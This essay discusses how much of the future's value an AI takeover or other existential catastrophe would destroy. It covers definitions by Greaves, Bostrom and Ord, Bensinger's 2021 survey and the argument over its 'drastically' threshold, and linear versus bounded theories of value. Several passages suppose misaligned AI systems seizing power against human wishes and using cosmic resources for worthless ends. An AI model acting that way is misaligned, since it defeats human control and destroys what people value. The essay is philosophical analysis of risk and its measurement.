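# How much of the future's value an AI catastrophe would destroy, and what that means for existential risk priorities

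## How the value of the future is measured and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much of the future's value a catastrophe would destroy. They worry largely about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. If such systems gained effectively all power, against human wishes, the result would be an AI takeover. If they then spread through space and turned the matter they found into something worthless, nearly everything the future could have held would be lost. If humanity instead ended up with half of the space within reach, and AI systems indifferent to human values held the rest, something would still have gone badly wrong, but what people made of their half might be very good. How much worse the first outcome is than the second, and whether both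 count as existential catastrophes, depend on how one measures the value of the future.

### The scale and its comparison futures

Expressing a loss as a percentage of the future's value requires defining both zero and 100 percent. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets zero at immediate and painless human extinction. The value of humanity's future is then the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct now. This excludes anything that does not depend on human survival, such as the pleasures of distant aliens. Because it uses only the difference between two futures, it also avoids having to define an absolutely neutral universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe.

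A value of 100 is the best feasible future, meaning the best one civilisation could reach in practice. A future's value can be negative, for instance if a permanent dictator wanted to make the world as bad as possible.

The fraction of value lost depends on which future the outcome is compared with. In an invented example, the best feasible future is worth 100. Without an AI takeover, civilisation would have reached a future worth only 10, because of poor institutions and mistaken values. A takeover leaves a future worth 2. The loss is 98% compared with the best feasible future, but 80% compared with what would otherwise have happened, since 8 of the 10 points are gone. Preventing the takeover would save those 8 points, but the other 90 would stay out of reach because of the poor institutions and mistaken values. If the takeover left a future worth −5, the two losses would be 105% and 150%.

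A near-total loss means a loss of about 98% or more of the future's value, and a partial loss means a lasting loss of roughly 5% to 90%. The takeover in the example is therefore a near-total loss by the first comparison and a partial loss by the second. People who quote different percentages for the same scenario may be comparing it with different futures.

Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so the second comparison must rely on expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, each weighted by its probability. That average already includes the chance of other disasters, which lowers it.

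The half-and-half future scores 50 on the scale if value is proportional to resources, people use their half as well as it would be used in the best feasible future, and what happens in the other half is neither good nor bad. But on a bounded view, where the total value of the future cannot exceed some maximum, half of space might be enough to achieve nearly all of that maximum value.

### Why the amounts are so large

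In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time over those billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.

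The figure is much higher if it includes cosmic resources, the matter and energy in space that a civilisation could eventually reach. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars, and assumes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster then means the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ potential lives a second, assuming that the resources around one star could support 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ or fewer.

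Bostrom concludes from these numbers that utilitarians who count all future lives equally should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years uses up at most about 1% of a billion-year future, and a smaller share of a longer one. One extra percentage point of existential risk reduces the future's expected value by 1%, so Bostrom argues that cutting the risk by that much is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that a life counts for about as much whenever it takes place.

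Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this type inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. He disputes, for example, Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Thorstad points out that this claim is about cumulative risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. Many longtermists, who give the far future great weight in present decisions, put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%.

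High background risk also reduces the expected value of averting a catastrophe. If each century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average, so averting one danger today would add little. Defenders of large estimates of the future's value can answer that risk will soon fall to a permanently low level, and much of the case for astronomical stakes depends on that claim. The dispute has less effect on the fraction of value lost, since an outcome can destroy 80% of either a short or a long future, but the absolute size of the loss still depends on whether risk falls.

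### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version specifies *premature* extinction, because physics will eventually end all life, and refers to the potential for *desirable* development, which introduces a value judgement. It also divides existential risks into four classes, in which "humanity" means all Earth-originating intelligent life and "technological maturity" means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

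| Class | What happens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses after a nuclear war and never recovers |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
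| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation attacks |

Many AI scenarios belong under flawed realisation, so whether they count as existential catastrophes depends largely on the two adverbs in its definition. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put the situation right afterwards, and "dismally" to mean that the outcome allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. A civilisation of unconscious machines might be immensely rich and capable but arguably contain no one for whom any of that matters. A future with vast numbers of minds much less happy than they could have been would also qualify as dismal. The half-and-half future probably would not, since half is not a small part.

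Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The destruction need not be complete, but most of the potential must be gone and very little can remain. He sorts the cases by which outcome becomes effectively permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because Ord too uses "humanity" as shorthand for a wider class of beings.

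Both definitions depend on the word "potential", and Greaves examines what it could mean. The most literal reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Her counterexample is a global dictatorship that advanced technology makes almost impossible to remove, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, yet the takeover is plainly the sort of event that should count as an existential catastrophe. Defining potential as expected value gives the right answer. If the future was worth 10 in expectation and a future under the regime is worth nothing, a 1% chance of full recovery leaves an expected value of 0.1, a loss of 99%.

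Another reading takes potential to be the value one could expect if humanity always followed the best course of action. Greaves rejects this because it assumes away the misconduct that makes many of these scenarios catastrophic in the first place. Her conclusion is that "potential", properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value. The test then takes roughly this form:

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

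Here E[V] is the expected value of the future before the event, C is the event, X is immediate painless extinction and α is some large fraction. The event counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than that fraction of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but considers 50% reasonable too. The takeover in the earlier example destroys 8 points out of 10, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%, which is one reason the choice of threshold is open to dispute.

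The words "if C" can be read in two ways. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out years later, anyone who simply updates on the news will see the expected value of the future collapse. The discovery itself will then count as an existential catastrophe, even though it caused none of the damage. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would bring about, holding fixed whatever had already happened. On that reading, the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

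She also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys, regardless of what anyone expected. This definition is simpler, but under it observers could not be sure whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe while there was any chance the regime would fall.

### Why human extinction is a different question

Under all of the wider definitions, an existential catastrophe can occur without human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

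The disappearance of the human species is not necessarily an existential catastrophe either. Bostrom allows that humans might change so much, through evolution or technology, that biologists would no longer class them as the same species, and he does not think this would necessarily be a catastrophe. Greaves extends the point to artificial successors, provided that they have the intelligence and capacity for experience that make humans matter. Even if an AI that feels nothing wiped out humanity, the outcome need not be an existential catastrophe in her sense if the AI then created large numbers of other beings with very good lives, however terrible it was for the people it killed.

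Ord's reasons for caring about human survival are partly different. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he argues that humans are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and can try to do what is best. Without them, nothing would be able to push the world towards what is good or just, and non-humans would also be worse off. But he adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

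The distinction makes little practical difference for most other dangers. If an asteroid killed everyone, the future would be empty unless another intelligent species evolved, which Bostrom thinks is far from certain. An AI takeover, however, leaves behind the system that carried it out. That system may be able to settle space and use cosmic resources on a scale humans never approached, so the value of the future depends on what it does with them and whether it leaves any room for people. Civilisation could therefore continue after AI caused human extinction, and the future could lose its value even if humans survived.

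Bostrom's classifications of AI catastrophe are not entirely consistent. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the causes of sudden extinction, with the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. A few pages later he listed a superintelligence that imposes its faulty goals among futures that realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. The second classification fits better under the wide meaning of "humanity" in the 2013 paper, because a machine that outlives its makers is itself intelligent life from Earth, or at least intelligence.

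Quantitative work often leaves out existential catastrophes other than extinction. Thorstad models every existential risk as a risk of extinction, partly for simplicity and partly because, on many views, little value would remain after the other kinds of catastrophe. That is fair for his purpose, but it can't establish how much value the future would still have after an AI takeover (its retained value).

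### Trajectory changes

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead drew attention to trajectory changes, which are lasting changes of any size in how good the future is. An existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change. Decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, or about who owns which parts of space, could produce milder ones if they became locked in.

*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two kinds of effect with a short formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x marks the action under study, and b marks a baseline in which one wastes one's time or money instead. The gain from the action is:

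(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value of changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second is the value of changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century, and that a strong world government would remove this risk but lead to a lasting authoritarianism that makes the future 5% worse. With K_b at 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the net effect of the world government is −4. It would still be the right choice under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

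This formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. That works well enough if all catastrophes leave about equally little value. But if one AI takeover would leave 2 points of value and another would leave 10, making the second more likely at the expense of the first would gain up to 8 points, and neither term of the formula includes that gain.

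## When the exact threshold for catastrophe matters and when it does not

Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe sets a numerical threshold for the share of value that an event must destroy. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe often omit this threshold. After Rob Bensinger published *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), people argued at length online about whether the omission matters.

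### Bensinger's survey

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Most of the recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy or one of two university research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A few had recently left OpenAI. In both questions he asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but he specified a different cause in each.

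| Cause of the loss | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | about 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | about 0.4 | 0.3 |

Respondents disagreed widely. One person answered the two questions with 0.019 and 0.02, and another with 0.98 and 0.96. On the question about unintended behaviour, MIRI staff averaged 0.8, while people who named another employer averaged 0.28. Bensinger had once predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his question about research, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group did. He warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that knowing how high he considers the risk may have swayed some of them.

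The written comments show that respondents read "drastically" in different ways. One person, who answered 0.2 to both questions, was unsure whether the phrase meant a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still, or a destroyed world or a future of very negative value. This person chose a compromise between the two readings and would have given a lower figure for ruined futures alone.

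Another respondent counted as a drastic loss a future in which human preferences are so incoherent that an AI can only mould them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. People who had reflected along a slightly different path would dislike the result. The respondent doubted that this was a central example. The person who answered 0.98 and 0.96 had much worse outcomes in mind, such as instant death followed by machines producing paperclips, but also counted a world that salvaged some value, though orders of magnitude less than people could have had.

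The comparison future also caused confusion. For the question about research, Bensinger specified an otherwise similar world that makes a huge effort on AI safety. His example was ten thousand well-coordinated researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do). He explicitly excluded a world where God hands over a perfect program. The question about unintended behaviour had no such note, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare. Another pointed out that near-optimal futures might require advanced AI, so a civilisation that never built any could count as a loss. That person answered 0.5 but thought the figure might be more like 0.15 on the most plausible narrow reading.

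### The argument over "drastically"

Linch Zhang, a commenter, first asked whether Bensinger meant a large share of the future's value or a large absolute amount. If the future's potential value is astronomical, losing 0.1% of it is a small share but still an astronomical amount. Bensinger replied that he meant a large share. As he understood it, each day's delay in settling space puts hundreds of thousands more stars out of reach, because distant galaxies are moving away. Almost any tiny effect today could therefore have enormous consequences in absolute terms, so a relative measure is needed to pick out the events that threaten much of the future's value.

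Zhang then asked how large a loss had to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger had written elsewhere in the discussion that losing one galaxy would not be one, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. Zhang found this debatable, because some longtermists might consider 90% of the possible value basically a success, and some respondents seemed to take a drastic reduction to mean a loss of more than 30% or 50%. Bensinger answered that a future with 90% of the value would be a success, because it would mean surviving some of the largest risks, but also an existential catastrophe. He thought a loss of 0.1% would be very bad but not quite an existential catastrophe.

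Bostrom's wording does not give a cut-off either. Zhang tried to derive one from Bostrom's calculation that a delay of 10 million years loses about as much value as a one-percentage-point increase in existential risk. By that calculation, a 100-year delay loses roughly one ten-millionth of the future's value, and Bostrom clearly does not regard such a delay as an existential catastrophe. This shows only that losses thousands of times smaller than the 0.1% Zhang and Bensinger were discussing do not count as existential catastrophes.

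Michael Aird, who had written *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020), thought that most people used a much higher threshold than Bensinger did. He guessed that they had in mind the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's potential, such as an event that cuts the expected value of the future to 10% or less of what it could have been. He would have called a loss of only 10% a trajectory change, not an existential catastrophe. As Aird's post records, Ord deliberately left the thresholds vague, but a 10% loss falls far short of Ord's definition, so Aird considered Bensinger's usage either unusual or inconsistent with Ord's.

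Bensinger found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe. He more often wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss. He could see a reason to draw a sharp line between the deaths of 40% and 90% of humanity, because the higher toll seemed much more likely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse. But he saw no similar jump between losing 40% and 90% of the future's value, either in the practical consequences or in the kinds of event that would cause the loss.

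Aird replied that he had been describing how people use the term, and that he did not necessarily think losses above 90% deserve more attention than losses of 1% to 90%. He called this essentially an open question, even for losses below 1%, though he leaned against focusing on those. He thought Ord favoured focusing on the largest losses, while Beckstead and the philosopher William MacAskill were less confident.

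Bensinger could imagine two reasons for keeping a high threshold. First, someone who thinks very few events would cause medium-sized losses might want a term that conveys how bad the likely outcomes are. Second, the word "existential" suggests a threat to humanity's existence, and so an outcome about as bad as extinction. After checking Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, he accepted that Bostrom's usage was probably close to Ord's, though he still found his own more useful. He suggested a new name, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for anything that destroys 5% or more of the future's value. Aird preferred to keep "trajectory change" and state the size of the loss.

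Separately from his views on the definition, Bensinger defended the survey's vague wording. Someone who had forecast the results said they had noticed the ambiguity but ignored it, because reading the phrase as "5% less" or "90% less" made no real difference to their forecasts. Bensinger agreed, and said he had not wanted people to get stuck on such details when many AGI catastrophe scenarios are extreme enough to make them unimportant. He added that whether the threshold is 80% or 50% hardly matters to anyone who expects a failure with AGI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value in almost every case.

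That statement is conditional, and Bensinger did not argue for the condition in the exchange. Whether the condition holds depends on what misaligned AI would do with cosmic resources, how much of that would be valuable, and what "AGI failure" covers. If the term covers only outcomes in which AI systems seize everything, near-total loss may follow almost by definition. A future in which humanity keeps half of space could then not count as AGI failure, even though Bensinger would call a loss of that size an existential catastrophe.

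### What one probability leaves out

Let L be the fraction of value lost, between 0 for no loss and 1 for total loss. A survey with a threshold t asks for P(L ≥ t), the probability that the loss is at least that large. The expected loss combines the answers at every possible threshold:

E[L] = ∫₀¹ P(L ≥ t) dt

The formula works because a loss of 0.6 meets every threshold from 0 to 0.6 and none above, so it contributes 0.6 to the total. Averaging over all possible losses gives the expected loss. On a graph of P(L ≥ t) against t, each survey answer is the height of the curve at one point, and the expected loss is the area under it.

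Two people might both think that AI has a 20% chance of failing and that no value is lost if it succeeds. One thinks a failure would destroy between 98% and 100% of the future's value, with every figure in that range equally likely. The other thinks a failure could destroy anywhere from 0% to 100%, again with every figure equally likely.

| Question | Failures lose 98–100% | Failures lose 0–100% |
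|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing at least 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Probability of losing at least 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of losing at least 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Probability of losing at least 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Probability of losing at least 99% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | 19.8% | 10% |

For someone who expects near-total losses, Bensinger is right that the exact threshold hardly matters. Any threshold from 50% to 90% gives the same probability of catastrophe, which almost equals the expected loss. Bensinger's 10% threshold and Aird's reading of Ord also give that probability. Only a threshold inside the narrow range where the losses fall, such as 99%, changes it.

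For the person who expects losses of every size, the threshold changes the answer a great deal. Raising it from 50% to 90% reduces the reported risk from 10% to 2%, and lowering it to 10% increases the risk to 18%, even though the person's beliefs about AI stay the same. The answer at the 90% threshold would also be easy to misread, because someone who sees a 2% chance of total loss and no chance of any smaller loss would also answer 2%, but would have an expected loss of 2% instead of 10%.

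The exact threshold matters little under Bensinger's condition that almost all failures lose 98% or more of the future's value. Suppose the chance of failure is 20%. If 19 in 20 failures lose 98–100% and losses from the rest are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the reported risk is 19.9% at the 10% threshold and 19.1% at the 90% threshold. If only half of failures are near-total, the two figures are 19% and 11%. Bensinger's argument assumes, but does not show, that almost all failures are near-total.

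At least one respondent, who answered 0.2 to both questions, apparently did not expect such clustering. They would have given different probabilities for ruined futures and for great futures that fell drastically short, so their answer depended on how they read the questions. The forecaster who ignored the ambiguity is weaker evidence for clustering, because someone predicting other people's answers may only expect most of them to picture the same extreme outcomes.

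The calculation also bears on Aird's open question. If losses spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those above 90% contribute only 1.9 points of the 10-point expected loss, while losses of 1% to 90% contribute 8.1 points. If every failure loses 98–100%, all of the expected loss comes from losses above 90%. Neither result shows which losses are easier to prevent, which also affects where effort does the most good. But anyone who argues for focusing on losses above 90% solely because they are larger needs a view on how likely smaller losses are.

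We can infer little about expected loss from the survey's median answer of 0.3 to the question about unintended behaviour. Suppose a respondent who gave this answer had a 10% threshold in mind. The expected loss could be as low as 3%, if the drastic outcomes barely reach the threshold and the others lose nothing, or as high as 37%, if the drastic outcomes lose everything and the others all fall just short of the threshold. With a 90% threshold, the same answer would imply an expected loss of between 27% and 93%. The upper figures require rather strange beliefs, but even the lower figures differ by a factor of nine.

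Outcomes worse than nothing are losses of more than 100%. Suppose that one in ten of the near-total failures instead produces a future as bad as the comparison future is good, a loss of 200%. Every threshold up to 90% still gives a 20% risk, but the expected loss rises from 19.8% to about 21.8%. The integral has to continue past 1 to include such cases. A survey cannot show whether any losses exceed 100% if all its thresholds are below 100%, no matter how many it uses.

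### Better survey questions

Zhang proposed that the question state a number, asking about a reduction of more than X% in the future's value. Bensinger agreed that he would probably use wording like that next time, partly because it would make expected-value calculations easier. A number would at least stop respondents from supplying their own thresholds. It would also reduce the influence of how a phrase sounds. A researcher who had run a similar survey suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" intuitively sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even though people intend both to mean basically the same thing.

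The popular shorthand "p(doom)", someone's probability that AI leads to disaster, has the same weakness, but worse. In the online essay *Varieties of Doom*, the writer recalls sometimes giving a figure of 12% in private conversation while feeling that "doom" was nebulous and mixed several concepts together. The essay adds that other people treated any figure above 10% as settling what to do about AI. That rule makes little sense when "doom" means losing 10% of the future's value to one person and 99% to another.

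A question with a numerical threshold is still ambiguous if it could refer to either the value actually lost or the fall in expected value, a distinction Greaves draws in defining existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI takeover leaves a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of recovering completely. The takeover halves the expected value of the future, which is below a 90% threshold for expected loss, but there is a 50% chance that the actual loss will exceed 90%. Bensinger asked what the value of the future *will* be, which suggests the actual loss, but a respondent used to thinking of catastrophes as drops in expected value could easily have answered on that basis instead.

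Asking about several thresholds would test Bensinger's assumption directly. Someone who gives nearly the same probability for losses of at least 10%, 50% and 90% expects the losses to cluster. One commenter suggested using some selection from 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and could imagine safety researchers either giving nearly identical answers throughout or diverging widely. The commenter advised against asking about all five at once because the list itself might influence the answers. For instance, several small thresholds could make partial losses seem more likely than respondents would otherwise have thought. Randomly assigning each respondent one threshold would avoid this, but with 44 respondents, each of five groups would have only about nine people. It would also be impossible to tell whether any one person expected the losses to cluster.

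Asking about more thresholds also narrows the range of possible expected losses. In the earlier example, the person who considers all losses from 0% to 100% equally likely after a failure has a true expected loss of 10%. Their answer at the 50% threshold alone is compatible with an expected loss anywhere from 5% to 55%. Their answers at all five thresholds narrow the range to between 6.6% and 14.2%.

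Zhang also suggested asking for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost. Cost-benefit calculations need this quantity, and it requires no threshold and can include outcomes worse than nothing. But a single figure does not show how the loss would come about. An expected loss of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything or the certainty of losing a tenth, and the two call for quite different precautions. The expected fraction is also harder to estimate, because respondents must judge the value of each outcome as well as its likelihood, and many of Bensinger's respondents already described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable.

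A survey could instead ask for the probability of failure, defined without reference to the size of the loss, and then for the average share of value lost if failure occurs. The two people in the table would both put the probability at 20%, but one would put the loss at 99% and the other at 50%. This would show that they agree about how likely AI is to go wrong and disagree about how much value that would destroy. They might disagree about what AI systems would do, or about ethics, since two people can expect the same future and still disagree about how much it is worth.

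## How theories of value change the size of the loss

*Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. Suppose an AI takeover leaves humanity only the solar system, where people flourish for as long as possible, while AI takes all the other systems and creates nothing good or bad in them. Depending on the theory of value, this outcome loses almost all of the future's value or almost none of it.

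### Linear and bounded views

On a linear view, twice as much of a good thing is twice as valuable, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. If humanity keeps only the solar system but uses it as well as possible, and the best feasible future would use every reachable star system equally well, humanity retains about 10⁻²² of that future's value and loses the rest.

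On a bounded view, a single star system might be enough to bring the future's value close to its ceiling. A simple formula shows how:

V = 1 − exp(−N/N₀)

V is the value of the future as a share of the ceiling, N is the number of star systems that someone uses well, and N₀ sets how quickly value approaches the ceiling. When N equals N₀, V is about 63%. The formula is only illustrative, since many other curves level off in a similar way and nobody knows what N₀ should be.

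| N₀ | Value retained with one star system | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% |

Raising N₀ from 0.2 to 50 turns the same outcome from a trivial loss into a near-total one, though that change is tiny compared with 10²² star systems. If N₀ is around 10²², the curve is nearly straight over most of the range humanity could reach, and the retained share is again about 10⁻²², to within a factor of two. A bounded view with a high enough ceiling therefore gives practically the same answer as a linear one.

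*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such percentages using gambles. A future is worth 63% of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 63% chance of the best feasible future and a 37% chance of extinction. On a linear view, a one-in-a-billion chance of using all 10²² star systems well, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guarantee of the flourishing solar system. Someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble on everyone's behalf. But many people find the ranking itself absurd, and avoiding it is one of the main attractions of bounded views.

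*Beyond Existential Risk* tests the same intuition on an imagined future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. They settle conflicts by bargaining, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer. The paper reports the intuition that no possible future is good enough to justify giving this up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who shares that intuition has to reject the linear view. But the intuition implies only that common-sense utopia has at least 0.1% of the value of the best possible future, so they could still believe that settling for common-sense utopia would lose 99.8% of that value.

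### Why a wonderful future could fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that even a common-sense utopia could miss most of the achievable value. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. They then ask how likely such a future is if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes.

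About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value if the other galaxies did little good. Other flaws might go unnoticed by the people living with them. If people owned digital minds as they own software today, the loss would be enormous even if those minds did not suffer, because they could have had much better lives. Giving them full rights would also carry a risk, since they could multiply quickly and soon outvote everyone else. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might then consider almost everything lost.

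Advanced technology would also make it matter more which theory of wellbeing is right. Today, money, health and education usually improve people's lives whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. But a future civilisation could build machines that feel constant bliss and have no friends or knowledge. Filling space with them might be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, and an almost complete waste if wellbeing consists of something else.

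Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose there are five factors: how much of space civilisation uses, how happy its members are, how free they are, how varied their lives are, and how well they treat digital minds. A future that scores 0.8 on every factor is worth 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A future that is perfect except for a score of 0.05 on its treatment of digital minds is worth only 0.05, even though its average score of 0.81 is slightly higher than the first future's.

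In this model, a catastrophe that halves one factor halves the value of the future, whatever the other factors are. If it cuts the future worth 0.33 to 0.16, the result is 50% worse than what would otherwise have happened and 84% worse than a perfect future. If humanity keeps only the solar system, the factor for space is 10⁻²² on a linear view, so even perfect scores on the other four factors make no practical difference.

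Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each factor is random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With n independent factors, the average value of the future is 2⁻ⁿ. With five, the average is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures reach about 0.48, which they treat as the best feasible value in this example. Half of all futures in the model fall below 0.0094, so they lose at least 98% of the best feasible value without any AI takeover.

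These figures depend heavily on how many factors there are and whether they are independent. With ten factors instead of five, the average drops from 1/32 to about 1/1,000. But a civilisation that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about other things too, so the factors may well be correlated. In the extreme case where all five always take the same value, the average rises to 1/6. The model shows that one flaw could be enough to ruin a future, but it can't establish how likely that is.

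### Which theories are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if only a small share of likely futures (say, under 1%) would count as mostly great without a special effort to aim for the best. They call it "easygoing" if many would. Linear views are fussy because, on these views, a mostly great future requires using most of the available resources, probably in close to the best way.

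Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy too, although they look less so because quantity can make up for poor use. If people settled all 10²² star systems but used them only a millionth as well as possible, they would lose 99.9999% of the value on a linear view. On a bounded view with N₀ at 1, the equivalent of 10¹⁶ well-used star systems would still be more than enough to reach the ceiling.

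A bounded view could set a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The good humanity could add would then depend on how well ancient societies fared and how many distant aliens are flourishing. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that such things should affect what is best to do today. The universe is also probably vast compared with the part humanity can reach. Suppose that civilisations elsewhere already use 10³⁰ star systems well, and that N₀ is also 10³⁰, so that the universe isn't already at its ceiling. Humanity's 10²² star systems then cover so little of the curve that it is almost straight over that range, so keeping only one of them again preserves about 10⁻²² of the value at stake.

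This argument works only if N₀ is large. If N₀ stayed at 1, the loss would still be 37% of the value humanity could add, because an exponential curve has the same shape from any starting point. But the universe would already be so close to the ceiling that humanity could add almost nothing.

A theory could avoid depending on distant civilisations by putting the ceiling only on the difference that humanity makes. But it can then rank one option above another even though the lower-ranked option is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value in the universe, and more likely to reach some levels.

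Such a theory also has to specify how to combine good and bad things. Suppose humanity uses all 10²² star systems well except for one, which it fills with suffering as bad as flourishing is good. If the theory subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve, almost nothing is lost. If it applies the curve to each separately and then subtracts, the loss is 63% with N₀ at 1 and over 99% with N₀ at 0.2. Someone who applies the curve separately with N₀ at 0.2 would therefore think that little is lost if humanity is left with only one of the 10²² star systems, but that nearly everything is lost if one system is filled with suffering and all the others are used well.

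Subtracting first gives an easygoing theory, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has a strange consequence. If millions of galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out the good in millions of others, the universe's value would be zero, and adding one flourishing star system would raise it to 63% of the ceiling with N₀ at 1. They conclude that only a narrow range of theories is easygoing, and that those theories are not very plausible. Their judgement of plausibility depends on which odd results seem worse, and someone with strong intuitions in favour of common-sense utopia might reasonably accept this one.

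Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, limits value in another way. It proposes that each additional experience adds less value once there are many similar ones, so a good future needs variety as well as quantity. For example, if all possible good experiences fell into 1,000 equally important types, and people in the solar system realised ten of them as fully as they could, they would retain 1% of the value. An AI that filled the other 10²² star systems with copies of one blissful experience would add only another 0.1%.

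In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that this theory does make a great future a very narrow target. Even a joyful and diverse civilisation could miss most of the possible value if all its members led human-like lives. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing a world of identical, excellent lives with a more varied one can make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that most people would not want to spend their own lives repeating their single best moment, and he thinks the same reasoning applies across lives. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* instead argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth valuing by living in different ways, and no theorist can work this out for them in advance.

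### How much better the best uses of resources are

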